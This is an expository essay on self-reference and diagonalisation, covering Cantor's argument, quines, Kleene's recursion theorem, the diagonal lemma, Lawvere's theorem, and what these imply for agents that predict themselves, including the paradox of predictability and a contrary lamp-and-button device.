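# Self-reference and diagonalisation in arguments about agents that predict themselves

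## The formal tools: diagonal functions, quines and fixed points

A sentence, a program or an agent is self-referential when it contains or produces a description of itself. Diagonalisation is a proof technique that Georg Cantor brought into set theory in the nineteenth century. It applies each item on a list to itself and changes the result, to obtain something that differs from every item on the list. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Alan Turing combined self-reference with diagonalisation to prove limits on formal proof, definitions of truth and computing machines. Philosophers, decision theorists and game theorists have since used the same techniques in arguments about agents that predict themselves or one another.

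Many of these arguments start from the informal claim that "I cannot predict myself, because I could always do the opposite." Whether this is true depends on what "predict" and "myself" mean. A predictor is any procedure that states what an agent will do. It may run the agent and observe the result, prove a sentence about the agent, announce a forecast to the agent, or assign a probability to each of the agent's possible acts. "Myself" may refer to the text of the agent's program, the function that the text computes, or the current run of the program. The reason given in the claim, "I could always do the opposite," also depends on the assumption that the prediction reaches the agent before it acts.

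A contrary agent obtains a prediction of its own act and then does something else. Other agents can predict themselves without paradox, as a program does when it prints "I will output 0" and then outputs 0. A reaction function describes both kinds of agent by mapping each prediction to the act that follows when someone makes it. A fixed point of a function is a value that the function maps to itself, so a fixed point of a reaction function is a prediction that comes true when made.

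### Programs and the functions they compute

A program is a finite text that a machine can run. A function, in the mathematical sense, is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, however anyone works the outputs out. Three small Python programs bring out the difference:

```python
def p(n): return 0
def q(n): return n - n
def r(n):
    while n > 0: pass
    return 0
```

The texts of `p` and `q` differ, but both programs return 0 on every natural number, so they compute the same function. Both are total, meaning that they halt on every input. Program `r` returns 0 on input 0 but runs forever on every larger input, so the function it computes is undefined on those inputs and is called partial.

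The programs `p` and `q` compute the same function, so any question about that function, such as whether the output is ever 1, has the same answer for both. Questions about their text can have different answers. For example, the text of `p` is shorter than twenty characters and the text of `q` is longer. An agent that has its own text can count the characters directly, but to learn what it will output, it may have to run the text, and the run may never end.

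### Cantor's diagonal

Suppose that someone lists functions from the natural numbers to {0, 1}, one function to a row, with the inputs along the top. The beginning of the list might look like this:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f₁ | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| f₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

The bold entries give the value of each function at its own row number: 0, 1, 0, 1. Swapping 0 and 1 gives 1, 0, 1, 0, the first four values of a new function d with d(n) = 1 − fₙ(n). Since d differs from each fₙ at input n, it is not on the list.

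For a table with four rows and four columns, counting is enough, since there are sixteen such rows and the table holds only four. The diagonal argument is useful for infinite lists. Adding d to the list does not make it complete. Higuchi (2025) points out in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that no larger table can fill the gap, because the same construction gives a new row that differs from each row in the larger table at that row's diagonal entry.

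Cantor's argument takes any list of functions and constructs a function that the list omits. The constructed function depends on the list, and no function is missing from every list, because any function can be written at the top of a new one. Informal arguments about prediction often move from "each predictor fails on some agent" to "some agent defeats every predictor", but diagonalisation supports only claims of the first form.

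The argument also needs less self-reference than its name suggests. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, proved that the changed entries need not lie on the diagonal. One can pick one row for each column, so that every row is picked at least once, and change the entry where that row and column cross. The new function still differs from every row in at least one entry. Yanofsky asks whether self-reference plays any role in such proofs but leaves the question open.

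### A program that prints its own text

Programs can refer to themselves. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own text without reading it from outside. It is named after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who studied sentences in which a phrase follows its own quotation. A program that opens its own file and prints the contents does not count, although one reader offered this as a solution to *Diagonalization Fixed Point Exercises*, a set of problems that leads from Cantor's theorem to the theorems of Gödel and Tarski.

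At first sight a quine looks impossible. To print a text, a program seems to need that text inside quotation marks, and no text can contain the whole of itself plus a pair of quotation marks and a print command. But a program can build a text longer than anything it stores. These two lines work in Python 3:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template in which `%r` marks where Python will insert a quoted string, `\n` is a line break, and `%%` is a single percent sign. The second line applies the template to its own quotation, since `s % s` inserts the quoted form of `s` at the `%r` in `s`. The output is `s = ` followed by the quoted template, which reproduces the first line, and then a line break and `print(s % s)`, which reproduces the second.

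At no point does anything contain itself. The stored template is shorter than the program, and the program uses it twice, as the frame and as the material that goes into the frame. Once the full text exists in memory, the program can do something other than print it:

```python
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

This program prints 67, the number of characters in its own three lines, including the two line breaks between them. A programmer could replace `len` with any other procedure that takes a text as input, making the matching change inside the template.

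### The recursion theorem

Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the trick works for every computational task. His recursion theorem applies to any program A that takes two inputs, a program text and a further input w. For every such A there is a program R that does the same thing on each input w as A does on the text of R and w. Either both halt with the same output or both run forever.

Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, gives a proof of a few lines. Let F be a program that takes a text m and prints the text of the following program:

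```
On input w:
  run m on input m, and call the output r;
  run A on r and w.
```

F runs neither m nor A. It only writes out these lines with m in the right place, so it halts on every input. Now give F its own text as input, and let R be the text that F prints. Since m is now F, R is this program:

```
On input w:
  run F on input F, and call the output r;
  run A on r and w.
```

We obtained R by running F on input F, so r, the output of that run, is the text of R. R therefore finishes by running A on its own text and w, as the theorem requires.

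F holds the template, and running F on F applies the template to itself, so both parts of the quine are present. If A is the program that ignores w and prints its other input, then R is a quine. Fenner stresses that no machine starts with its own description. R first computes its description, then carries out its task. A programmer can therefore include the line "let r be my own text" in any program. This line gives the program its own text but not the output of that text, which the program would still have to compute.

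Hartley Rogers later gave the theorem an equivalent form. For any total program f that turns program texts into program texts, there is a program R such that R and f(R) compute the same function. This follows from Kleene's version, which guarantees a program R that obtains its own text, computes f(R), and runs the result on its input. R is a fixed point in behaviour, but the texts R and f(R) usually differ. For instance, if f adds a useless line to every program, no text is a fixed point of f, but every program computes the same function as its longer version.

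Agents that reason about each other need a version of the recursion theorem for two programs. By Raymond Smullyan's double recursion theorem, which Fenner also proves, for any two tasks there are programs R and S that carry them out, each with access to the text of both programs.

### The diagonal lemma

In logic, formulas take the place of programs. We work in a formal theory strong enough for elementary arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the natural numbers. A mechanical rule assigns a code number to every formula, so formulas about numbers can express facts about formulas. We write ⌜G⌝ for the code of a sentence G. Inside a formula, ⌜G⌝ stands for the code's numeral, the expression in the formal language that names that number.

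The diagonal lemma states that for every formula F(x) with one free variable there is a sentence G such that the theory proves

G ↔ F(⌜G⌝).

The proof in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) uses a function called diag. If u is the code of a formula with one free variable, diag(u) is the code of the sentence obtained by replacing that variable with the numeral for u. Computing diag(u) is a mechanical operation on text, so some formula of arithmetic expresses "v = diag(u)", and the theory can prove that diag has exactly one value for each u. Now let A(u) be the formula "there is a v such that v = diag(u) and F(v)", which is complete before anyone computes its code. Let a be its code, and let G be the sentence A(a). By the definition of diag, diag(a) is the code of G. The theory can verify this computation, so it proves that G, which states that F holds of diag(a), is equivalent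 to F(⌜G⌝).

Logicians have long found the usual proof of the diagonal lemma easier to check than to understand. *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (2020) quotes Kotlarski, who called it "short, but tricky and difficult to conceptualize". In *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox*, Serény proposes reading it as a translation of Grelling's paradox about adjectives. "Polysyllabic" describes itself and "monosyllabic" does not. Grelling's question is whether the adjective "does not describe itself" describes itself, and either answer implies the other. In the translation, adjectives become formulas with one free variable, and describing oneself becomes being true of one's own code. The lemma allows any property F where Grelling has "not". The formula A(u) then amounts to "the result of applying u to itself has property F", and G is the result of applying A to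 itself.

The lemma makes G provably equivalent to F(⌜G⌝), but the two are in general different sentences. This is weaker than popular accounts suggest when they describe G as asserting "I have property F". G contains the numeral for the code of A, not the numeral for its own code. In the usual codings it could not contain its own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* notes, because a sentence's code is larger than any number whose numeral occurs in it. A reader of *Diagonalization Fixed Point Exercises* ran into this difficulty when trying to define G as "for every x, if x = ⌜G⌝ then F(x)". Another reader objected that ⌜G⌝ does not exist until G does, so it cannot be used to define G.

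Provable equivalence can also hold for a sentence that hardly seems to be about itself. Let F(x) be "x = x". The sentence "0 = 0" then meets every requirement on G, since the theory proves both "0 = 0" and the statement that the code of "0 = 0" equals itself. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) distinguishes the indirect self-reference that the lemma yields from direct self-reference. In *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I*, Halbach and Visser ask what it could mean for a sentence of arithmetic to ascribe a property to itself. They find that the behaviour of supposedly self-referential sentences depends on the coding, the formula that expresses the property, and the method used to produce the fixed point.

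For arguments about agents, the weaker reading is usually enough. An agent that reasons by proof can swap G and F(⌜G⌝) at any step, whatever G is "about". But the theory must prove the equivalence, because an agent that acts only on what it can prove could not use an equivalence that was true but that it could not prove. *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* distinguishes the syntactic version of the lemma above from a semantic version, in which the equivalence is merely true of the natural numbers. Löb's theorem, which governs what such an agent can prove about its own proofs, relies on the syntactic version.

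### Lawvere's theorem

In 1969 William Lawvere showed that the same short calculation underlies Cantor's theorem and the limitative theorems of logic. He used category theory, an abstract theory of mathematical structures, and Yanofsky later restated the result for plain sets and functions.

Let A and Y be sets, and let T be a table that gives a value T(a, b) in Y for every a and b in A. Row a of the table is the function that takes b to T(a, b). The theorem is that if every function from A to Y occurs as a row, then every map g from Y to Y has a fixed point. To prove it, define h(b) = g(T(b, b)), which means: read off the diagonal and apply g. Since h is a function from A to Y, it occurs as a row, say row a. So T(a, b) = g(T(b, b)) for every b. Setting b equal to a gives

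T(a, a) = g(T(a, a)),

and T(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

The contrapositive is an impossibility result: if some map from Y to Y has no fixed point, then no table lists every function from A to Y. Taking Y = {0, 1} and letting g swap the two values gives Cantor's theorem. For plain sets, the theorem is useful only as an impossibility result, because whenever Y has at least two elements, some map from Y to Y has no fixed point. One such map sends a chosen element to another element and everything else to the chosen one. Higuchi concludes that a full table exists exactly when A is nonempty and Y has a single element. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010), which extends the theorem to a paradox about the beliefs of players in a game, makes the same point about sets.

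Yanofsky points out that the theorem's proof needs only one row of the table, the row for h. If a table contains that row, g has a fixed point, however many other functions the table omits. This makes the theorem usable for constructing self-reference. The diagonal lemma is an example. Its table has rows and columns labelled with formulas in one free variable, and the entry in row H and column B is the sentence H(⌜B⌝). The function g takes a sentence P to the sentence F(⌜P⌝), so h takes B to F(⌜B(⌜B⌝)⌝). The row for A, the formula from the lemma's proof, matches h up to provable equivalence, and its diagonal entry A(⌜A⌝) is G. For the recursion theorem, the entries are programs, two entries count as equal if they compute the same function, and the program F supplies the required row.

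Yanofsky's version works "up to provable equivalence", taking classes of provably equivalent sentences as its values, but the map from P to F(⌜P⌝) is not well defined on these classes. Two distinct equivalent sentences have different codes, and a property such as "x is even" may hold of one code and fail of the other. Higuchi avoids the problem by working with the codes of particular sentences throughout. Confusing `p` with `q` is a similar mistake, because a procedure that acts on texts may treat two texts differently even when they compute the same function. The problem does not affect the direct proofs of the two theorems, since each step deals with one definite text.

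Computable functions show both uses of the theorem side by side. Suppose that a total program T had among its rows every total computable function from the natural numbers to {0, 1}. Then h(b) = 1 − T(b, b) would also be total and computable, so it would be a row, and swapping 0 and 1 would have a fixed point. It has none, and so no such program T exists. Yet it is easy to list all programs if partial ones may appear. Order the texts by length, and alphabetically within each length, and let T(a, b) be the output of program number a on input b. The diagonal program, which runs program b on input b and returns 1 if the answer is 0 and 0 if it is anything else, now does appear on the list. At its own number the calculation still demands a value equal to its own opposite. No contradiction follows, because the program runs forever there and the value is undefined. (Turing's halting problem, the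 question whether a given program halts, arises at this point.)

### Three versions of negation

What a diagonal argument proves about a contrary agent therefore depends on which values a prediction may take. Negation, the obvious reaction function for such an agent, comes in three versions:

| Values that a prediction may take | Reaction | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | x goes to 1 − x | none |
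| 0, 1 or undefined | 0 and 1 change places, undefined stays undefined | undefined |
| any number from 0 to 1 | x goes to 1 − x | 1/2 |

If the predictor must announce 0 or 1 and the agent hears the announcement, every announcement is false. The informal claim at the start is correct for this agent and this kind of prediction.

Allowing an undefined value changes the outcome, as an exercise by Fenner shows. It describes a machine that, when started on the empty input, runs itself on the empty input and then gives the opposite answer. Such a machine exists by the recursion theorem. If it accepts, the run inside it also accepts, because that is the same machine on the same input, and so the machine must reject. Assuming that it rejects leads to a similar contradiction. The machine therefore never answers. It starts a copy of itself, which starts another, and so on without end, so it never completes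 a prediction of itself and never makes a false one.

However, a third value does not always produce a fixed point. Yanofsky discusses a strengthened liar sentence with the values true, false and meaningless. The corresponding map takes true to false and the other two values to true, so it has no fixed point. A contrary agent would follow the same pattern if it could detect that no prediction was ever going to come and then output 1. No program can do this in every case, since it would have to solve the halting problem. A program can set a deadline and output 1 if no prediction has arrived by then. But "no answer by the deadline" is observable, unlike a run that never ends, and when it replaces "undefined" as the third value, the reaction function again has no fixed point.

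Suppose a predictor announces a probability x, from 0 to 1, that an agent will output 1, and the agent then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If the predictor announces one half, the agent tosses a fair coin, and the announcement is correct. This fixed point exists because 1 − x changes continuously with x, is above x when x is 0, and is below x when x is 1, so the two must be equal somewhere in between. The argument uses neither a table nor self-application. *Fixed Point Discussion*, an essay on families of fixed-point theorems, calls such fixed points topological and distinguishes them from diagonal ones, which come from feeding a function its own code. Topological theorems, of which Brouwer's is the central example, guarantee that a fixed point exists but don't show where it is.

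Here the equation x = 1 − x is easy to solve by hand, but a predictor that only kept correcting itself would not find the solution. If it announced 0.3, the agent would respond with 0.7. If it then announced 0.7, the agent would respond with 0.3, and the predictor would alternate between the two forever. When the agent's reaction function is not continuous, a solution may not exist at all. For example, an agent might be certain to output 1 when it is told any probability up to one half, and certain to output 0 when it is told anything higher. Its reaction function jumps from 1 to 0 without ever equalling the announced probability, so no announcement is correct.

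## Can an agent contain a complete model of itself?

According to a familiar argument, no finite agent can contain a complete model of itself. The model would be part of the agent, so a complete model would have to include a model of the model, which would have to include a further model, and so on without end. A finite agent has no room for infinitely many models. The argument concludes that the agent's self-model must leave something out, and that the agent therefore cannot predict everything about its own future.

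The philosopher Karl Popper developed a version of this argument in a two-part paper of 1950 and later in his book *The Open Universe*, arguing against the idea that science could in principle predict everything. Baczyński (1999) explains in *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera* that Popper replaced Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that calculates the whole future of the universe, with a machine inside the universe that obeys physical laws and measures its surroundings with finite precision. Popper argued that no such machine could predict all of its own future states. Since the machine also affects its surroundings, it could not predict all of their future states either. He compared the machine to a man drawing a plan of the room in which he sits. The plan is never complete, because it never shows the movement his hand is making at that moment.

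In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009), Rummens and Cuypers find three arguments in Popper's 1950 paper. Two resemble the story of the plan: a physical predictor cannot describe its own act of describing, and it cannot hold enough information about itself. The third relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Popper imagines a computer that will later face an undecidable question about the consistency of its own information, and he argues that it cannot predict whether it will be able to answer. Rummens and Cuypers reply that nothing forces the computer to consider the question. A better predictor would respond to such questions with an error message, which it could easily predict. They add that Popper seems to have had doubts about his case.

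A related argument starts from the size of the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the problems facing agents that are part of their environment, concludes that such an agent cannot store an accurate, detailed model of its environment, because the environment contains the agent and is therefore larger. This holds if an accurate model must be about as large as the thing it describes, but some models are much smaller. The instruction "print the digit 7 a million times" describes a million-character text exactly. Later in the survey, an agent and a toy universe refer to each other's programs using quines, although the agent is part of that universe.

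These arguments use "a model of itself" for at least four different things:

- the text of the agent's program;
- a record of everything now in the agent's memory;
- a simulation of the agent, which the agent runs;
- knowledge of what the agent will output.

### Holding one's own program text

A finite agent can hold the whole text of its own program, because the recursion theorem lets a programmer add the line "let r be my own text" to any program. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) uses the theorem to show that any deterministic system able to run arbitrary programs can contain a complete formal description of itself. The description is the text of a quine, a program that prints itself whatever its input.

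The regress does not arise here because the program contains instructions for producing its text, and these are shorter than the text. A program also does not have to be larger than another program to produce it. A programmer can write a Python program that prints a Java program that prints the original Python program, so each prints a full description of the other.

This use of quines is limited because a program's text describes behaviour only relative to a machine that runs it. The Python quine does not describe the Python interpreter or the computer's circuits. A more general objection is that quines avoid the regress only within a formal system of deterministic string-rewriting rules, whose assumptions also need support. By the Münchhausen trilemma, any attempt to justify an assumption goes on forever, runs in a circle or stops at something unproved. The trilemma applies to every mathematical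 result, but it concerns reasons for beliefs, so it gives no ground for thinking that a program with its own text must contain an endless series of models.

The recursion theorem also does not settle whether any particular agent has access to its own code. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, makes this point about the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary prediction machine from a story by Demski. He argues that a machine-learning system does not automatically know its own code, just as people do not understand brains merely because they have them. It would have to learn about itself from observations, as a neuroscience student learns about their own brain.

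### Holding one's full memory state

Suppose an agent has N bits of memory and reserves m of them, fewer than N, for a record of the whole memory, including the record itself. An exact copy would need N bits, so it cannot fit, but a compressed record sometimes can. If a fixed rule decodes each of the 2ᵐ possible records into one full memory state, then at most 2ᵐ of the 2ᴺ possible states contain a correct record of themselves. If N is 1,000 and m is 990, that is at most one state in 1,024.

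Suppose an agent has a four-bit memory in which the first two bits are the record and the decoding rule is "write the record twice". The states 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111 contain complete descriptions of themselves, and the other twelve do not. The regress argument is therefore right that a finite agent cannot always hold a complete record of its current memory, but wrong if it is taken to mean that no finite memory state can ever describe itself.

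An infinite memory does not have this limit. If its cells are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and cell 2k + 1 always has the same content as cell k, then the odd-numbered cells hold a copy of the entire memory. That copy includes a copy of itself, in cells 3, 7, 11 and so on. The series of copies never ends, but no contradiction follows. Rummens and Cuypers allow their predictor unlimited capacity to represent information because they want to identify a failure of prediction that no amount of memory could prevent.

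The nesting of plans within plans is not much of an obstacle for Popper's man with the plan if his drawing needs only finite precision. At a scale of 1 to 50, a room five metres wide becomes a plan ten centimetres wide. The plan inside that plan is two millimetres wide, and the next would be 0.04 millimetres wide, finer than a pencil line. Timing is a harder problem, since each stroke that records a movement of his hand is itself a new movement. But he can record what his hand did a minute ago. Similarly, an agent that has left more than half of its memory blank can copy the used part into the blank part, and then has a complete record of its memory as it was before the copying began.

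Svozil's paper also proves a limit on self-inspection, but this result does not concern memory size. Let M be a set of measurements and O the set of their possible outcomes, and let g(m, h) be the outcome when measurement h is applied to m. Svozil assumes that measuring always changes what it measures, and he represents the change by a function δ from outcomes to outcomes with no fixed point. He then defines

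u(m) = δ(g(m, m)).

By Cantor's argument, no measurement in M produces u, because applying such a measurement to itself would give δ a fixed point.

If there are at least two possible outcomes, the measurements in M leave out some function whether or not measuring disturbs anything, because one can always choose a δ without a fixed point. The physics matters only if δ represents the actual disturbance, which must then change every outcome. Svozil accepts that in classical physics the disturbance could be made as small as one liked, for instance by coupling a very light measuring device to a very heavy object. He argues that quantum mechanics rules this out because any interaction exchanges at least one quantum. However, an interaction can disturb a system without changing the outcome. In textbook quantum mechanics, an ideal measurement gives the same result when repeated immediately. The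 exchange of a quantum therefore does not by itself justify the proof's assumption that every outcome changes.

### Running oneself

An agent that has its own text can try to find out what it will do by running the text. The following three programs take no input, and each begins by obtaining its own text:

```
same:
  let r be my own text
  run r, and call the output x
  return x

plus:
  let r be my own text
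  run r, and call the output x
  return x + 1

brief:
  let r be my own text
  run r for at most n steps
  if that run halted, return its output
  otherwise return 0
```

Neither `plus` nor `same` ever halts, although only `plus` looks contradictory. Its output x would have to satisfy x = x + 1, while the output of `same` would only have to satisfy x = x, which is true of every number.

To see why, suppose that `same` halts after T steps. Its run includes a complete simulated run of `same`, which also has T steps, because it is the same program with the same (empty) input. Simulating a step takes at least one real step. The outer run also takes at least one step to obtain the text, so

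T ≥ T + 1.

No finite number satisfies this inequality, so `same` runs forever. The argument does not depend on what the program does with x, so it also applies to `plus`. A faster computer would not help, since it would speed up the outer run and the simulated run equally.

There is another proof that `plus` never returns a value. If its simulation returned x, `plus` would return x + 1, but a program with no input cannot return both. This proof doesn't work for `same`, because `same` and its simulation could both return 5 without contradiction. `same` still never returns a value, because each copy needs an answer from the copy inside it and no copy produces one.

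John_Maxwell describes how the Predict-O-Matic could get into this position. He imagines that it models most of the world roughly and examines a part more closely when the details matter for the question. If its own next prediction matters, the machine simulates itself, the simulated machine simulates itself in turn, and the Predict-O-Matic has "stepped into a hall of mirrors". He considers this useless but not necessarily dangerous. He also asks what would happen if the machine noticed that the simulated computation was similar to the one it was already running. For `same`, noticing this would stop the regress but leave the machine with only the equation x = x, which does not favour any answer.

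A commenter on the post, evhub, argued that a trained predictor would tend not to store a separate model of itself. Its prediction machinery already contains the information, so a simpler system would reuse that machinery instead of keeping a second copy in memory. But if the predictor had to answer a question about its next output by putting the same question to that machinery, it would behave like `same`.

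The program `brief` halts because it gives up after n simulated steps. The simulated run never finishes within those steps, however large n is. If it did, the outer run would include all of its steps and at least one more, but the two runs must have the same length. So `brief` always returns 0. Changing its third line to return the output plus 1 would make no difference, because the simulation would still never produce an output.

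Suppose that simulating one step takes ten real steps and that n is one million. Ignoring the time needed to obtain the text, the first simulated copy of `brief` runs for a million steps. It simulates about 100,000 steps of a second copy, which simulates about 10,000 steps of a third. The seventh copy runs for only one step. The nesting is therefore finite, and none of the simulated copies finishes.

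A program can run its own text without running forever if the input gets smaller each time. To compute 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, a program can run itself on input 4 and multiply the result by 5. The run on 4 contains a run on 3, and so on down to 0, where the program returns 1 without running itself again. Each run takes longer than the run it contains, but no run contains itself, so no run has to take longer than itself.

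The running-time argument also shows that a program cannot look ahead by simulating the whole of its current run, because after k steps it has simulated fewer than k steps. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, points out that one can predict an algorithm's exact state after a trillion steps even when one cannot tell whether it will ever do some particular thing. A separate, faster computer could work out that state in advance by simulation, but the program itself could not. Syrakos also holds that a physical system cannot predict itself perfectly, even when nothing acts against the prediction. The running-time argument supports this for a system that predicts itself by simulating its every detail, but it does not apply to a system that predicts only its output, using some shorter method.

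### Knowing one's own output

When a program prints "I will return 0" and then returns 0, its programmer knew the answer and wrote it in. A program can also work out the answer from its text:

```
let r be my own text
list the lines of r that begin with "return"
if the list contains only "return 0", print "I will return 0"
return 0
```

This program reads r once, without running it, and finds a single line that begins with "return". The prediction also relies on the program having no loops and never running another program, which makes it certain to reach its last line. A more careful version could also check this in the text.

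Reasoning can also be much faster than simulation. Consider a program that starts with 1 and multiplies by 7 a million times. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1, and a million is divisible by 4, so the result will end in 1. The program can read the 7 and the million from its own text, do this short calculation and correctly predict the last digit before it starts multiplying, without working out the other digits. The argument that `brief` returns 0 is a similar shortcut, since it takes only a few lines to establish a result that no simulation inside `brief` can.

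According to Baczyński, Popper also argues that if scientists could know today what science will discover in a thousand years, those discoveries would belong to the present. Popper concludes that scientists cannot predict what they will know tomorrow, and infers that they cannot predict how they will act tomorrow either. Plausibly, nobody can state a discovery before making it, but the inference holds only for actions that depend on the discovery. For example, a program that returns 0 whatever it learns can predict its output without predicting what it will learn.

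No method of this kind works for every program. Svozil warns that a complete self-description does not make an agent omniscient, because the halting problem makes some behaviour of deterministic machines impossible to predict in general. An agent may still predict itself well enough for its purposes with a rough model. John_Maxwell suggests that a monitoring process could detect when the Predict-O-Matic's self-simulation was using up computation without producing results, and replace it with a coarser model. His follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, calls the coarser model an "outside view" model, which might consist of little more than the machine's record of past predictions.

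John_Maxwell doubted that the Predict-O-Matic could know its next prediction while still working it out, since it would already have to have made the prediction. Demski replied in a comment on the post that the machine might have good, though imperfect, guesses about what it was going to predict. He added that if the machine uses these guesses to adjust its predictions and begins to anticipate those adjustments too, its output may change too fast for it to learn, and it can then no longer know that output in as much detail.

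## The device that does the opposite of what is predicted

A box has a red lamp, a green lamp, a red button and a green button. Each button is wired to the lamp of the other colour, so pressing the red button at 11:59 makes the green lamp light at noon, and pressing the green button makes the red lamp light. A predictor has to state which lamp will light, and it gives its answer by pressing the button of that colour at 11:59. Suppose that the world is deterministic, meaning that its state at one time and the laws of nature together fix its state at every later time. Suppose also that the predictor knows that state, the laws and the wiring, and has unlimited computing power. Whichever button it presses, the other lamp lights, even though a predictor with this knowledge and computing power ought to be able to give the right answer.

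Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. The version with lamps is recent; Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* adapts it from the philosopher Richard Holton. The debate began in 1960, when the brain researcher Donald MacKay argued that a person's choice is "logically indeterminate" until she makes it, even if her brain is deterministic. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined a person whose strongest motive is to defy prediction, and inferred that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. Lewis and Richardson's *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) replied that his argument relied on a hidden premise. P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans criticised MacKay in 1970, pointing out that a programmed computer could defy predictions just as well as a person. The debate then died down until Rummens and Cuypers revived it.

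### Four premises that cannot all be true

Red is 0 and green is 1. Let P be the colour of the button that the predictor presses, and A the colour of the lamp that lights. The prediction is correct if P = A. The box is a contrary agent whose reaction function is negation, so A = 1 − P. A correct prediction would therefore require P = 1 − P, but negation has no fixed point among 0 and 1, so the prediction is wrong whichever button the predictor presses.

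The story rests on four premises:

1. The earlier state of the world and the laws fix which lamp will light.
2. If they fix this, the predictor works out which lamp it is and presses the button of that colour.
3. The signal from the button reaches the box before noon.
4. When a signal reaches the box in time, the box lights the lamp of the other colour.

By premises 1 and 2, P = A. By premises 3 and 4, A = 1 − P. So A = 1 − A, which means at least one premise is false. The contradiction doesn't show which, because any three of them can be true together. If chance decides which button the predictor presses, the earlier state determines only that the button and lamp will differ in colour, so the predictor has no answer to work out. If the predictor gets the answer wrong, it presses red and the green lamp lights. If the signal never arrives, the box might light the red lamp by default, as the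 predictor foresaw. If a wire has come loose, the predictor can foresee that, press red and be right. For this reason, Dorst denies in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the case is strictly a paradox. A perfect predictor and a contrary device can exist in the same world, as long as the prediction does not reach the device or the device malfunctions.

Determinism's role in the argument is to make the predictor's success seem inevitable. The assumption that the predictor always presses the right button, whether by calculation, luck or some other means, contradicts premises 3 and 4 by itself, even if determinism is false.

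### Fixed, computable and announced

Three claims about the box are easy to confuse:

- the earlier state and the laws fix which lamp will light;
- someone outside the world can compute which lamp will light;
- a system inside the world can compute which lamp will light and announce it correctly to the box.

Rummens and Cuypers distinguish the last two as external and embedded predictability. Let U₀ be the state of the world at some time before 11:59. Since the world is deterministic, U₀ fixes both the button and the lamp, so there are functions g and h with P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀). An external observer makes a separate prediction P\*, which is not an event in the world, and needs P\* = A. This gives three equations in three unknowns, which always have a solution. The embedded predictor instead needs P = A, which gives three equations in only two unknowns. The first two equations already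 fix P and A, so the third holds only if g(U₀) = h(U₀), which the wiring of the box prevents.

Suppose the predictor's program contains the rule "if no announcement would be correct, press red". The predictor presses red and the green lamp lights. An external observer can work this out from U₀ and the laws. Rummens and Cuypers note that the predictor can too, but the knowledge does not help it announce correctly, because if it pressed green, the red lamp would light.

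Rummens and Cuypers suggest that the paradox arises because an embedded prediction is a physical event and so has effects of its own. Rummens (2022) qualifies this in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*. If the predictor has computed the right answer and stored it in memory, its prediction is both physical and correct, but the predictor cannot reveal it without making it false. Similarly, a bystander who knows about the press-red rule can write "green" in a notebook and be right, despite also being part of the world. Being inside the world therefore matters only because it makes it possible for the prediction to affect the box. In an example from Rummens and Cuypers, an astronomer's calculations exert a gravitational pull on Jupiter, but the pull is too weak to spoil a prediction of the planet's orbit. Rummens concedes that it is unclear what powers an observer outside the universe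 would have, and suggests that this may be a good reason to drop the notion of external predictability.

The fact that the outcome is fixed doesn't imply that anyone can compute it. According to Dorst, the philosopher Richard Boyd suggested in 1972 that there might be no algorithm for computing later states from earlier ones. Longley's *On the calculating power of Laplace's demon* distinguishes "ontological" notions of determinism from "epistemological" ones, which depend on what one counts as computable. The box is simple enough that the difference between being fixed and being computable doesn't matter.

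### A device that works out the prediction for itself

In Scriven's original argument, the person who wants to defy prediction, whom Lewis and Richardson call the avoider, has the same information and ability to calculate as the predictor. The avoider works out the prediction without being told it, by repeating the predictor's calculation, and then does something else. Scriven inferred that the information either implies a false prediction or implies none. Rummens and Cuypers object that he confused what the information implies with what the predictor can physically deduce and still get right. In the press-red case, the information implies that the green lamp will light, even though the predictor presses red.

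Lewis and Richardson objected to a different part of the argument. The predictor's failure is interesting only if it had enough computing power to finish its calculation, and the avoider is certain to succeed only if it had enough to finish repeating that calculation. But how much each needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose, to simplify, that each can finish only by doing more steps than the other. If the predictor can do a million steps, it finishes when the avoider can do only 900,000, but the avoider finishes instead when it can do 1.1 million. They cannot both finish, because they cannot each do more steps than the other.

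Scriven needed a case in which the predictor and the avoider both do enough calculation. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that there is such a case the Compatibility Premise, and see no reason to accept it. They think the premise is easy to miss because "Both can in principle do enough calculation" is ambiguous. It may mean that for any avoider there could be a predictor with enough power, and for any predictor an avoider with enough. It may also mean that a predictor and an avoider could both have enough power against each other, which is the Compatibility Premise. Without that premise, the argument shows only that each predictor fails against some avoider, whereas Scriven wanted one avoider who defeats every predictor.

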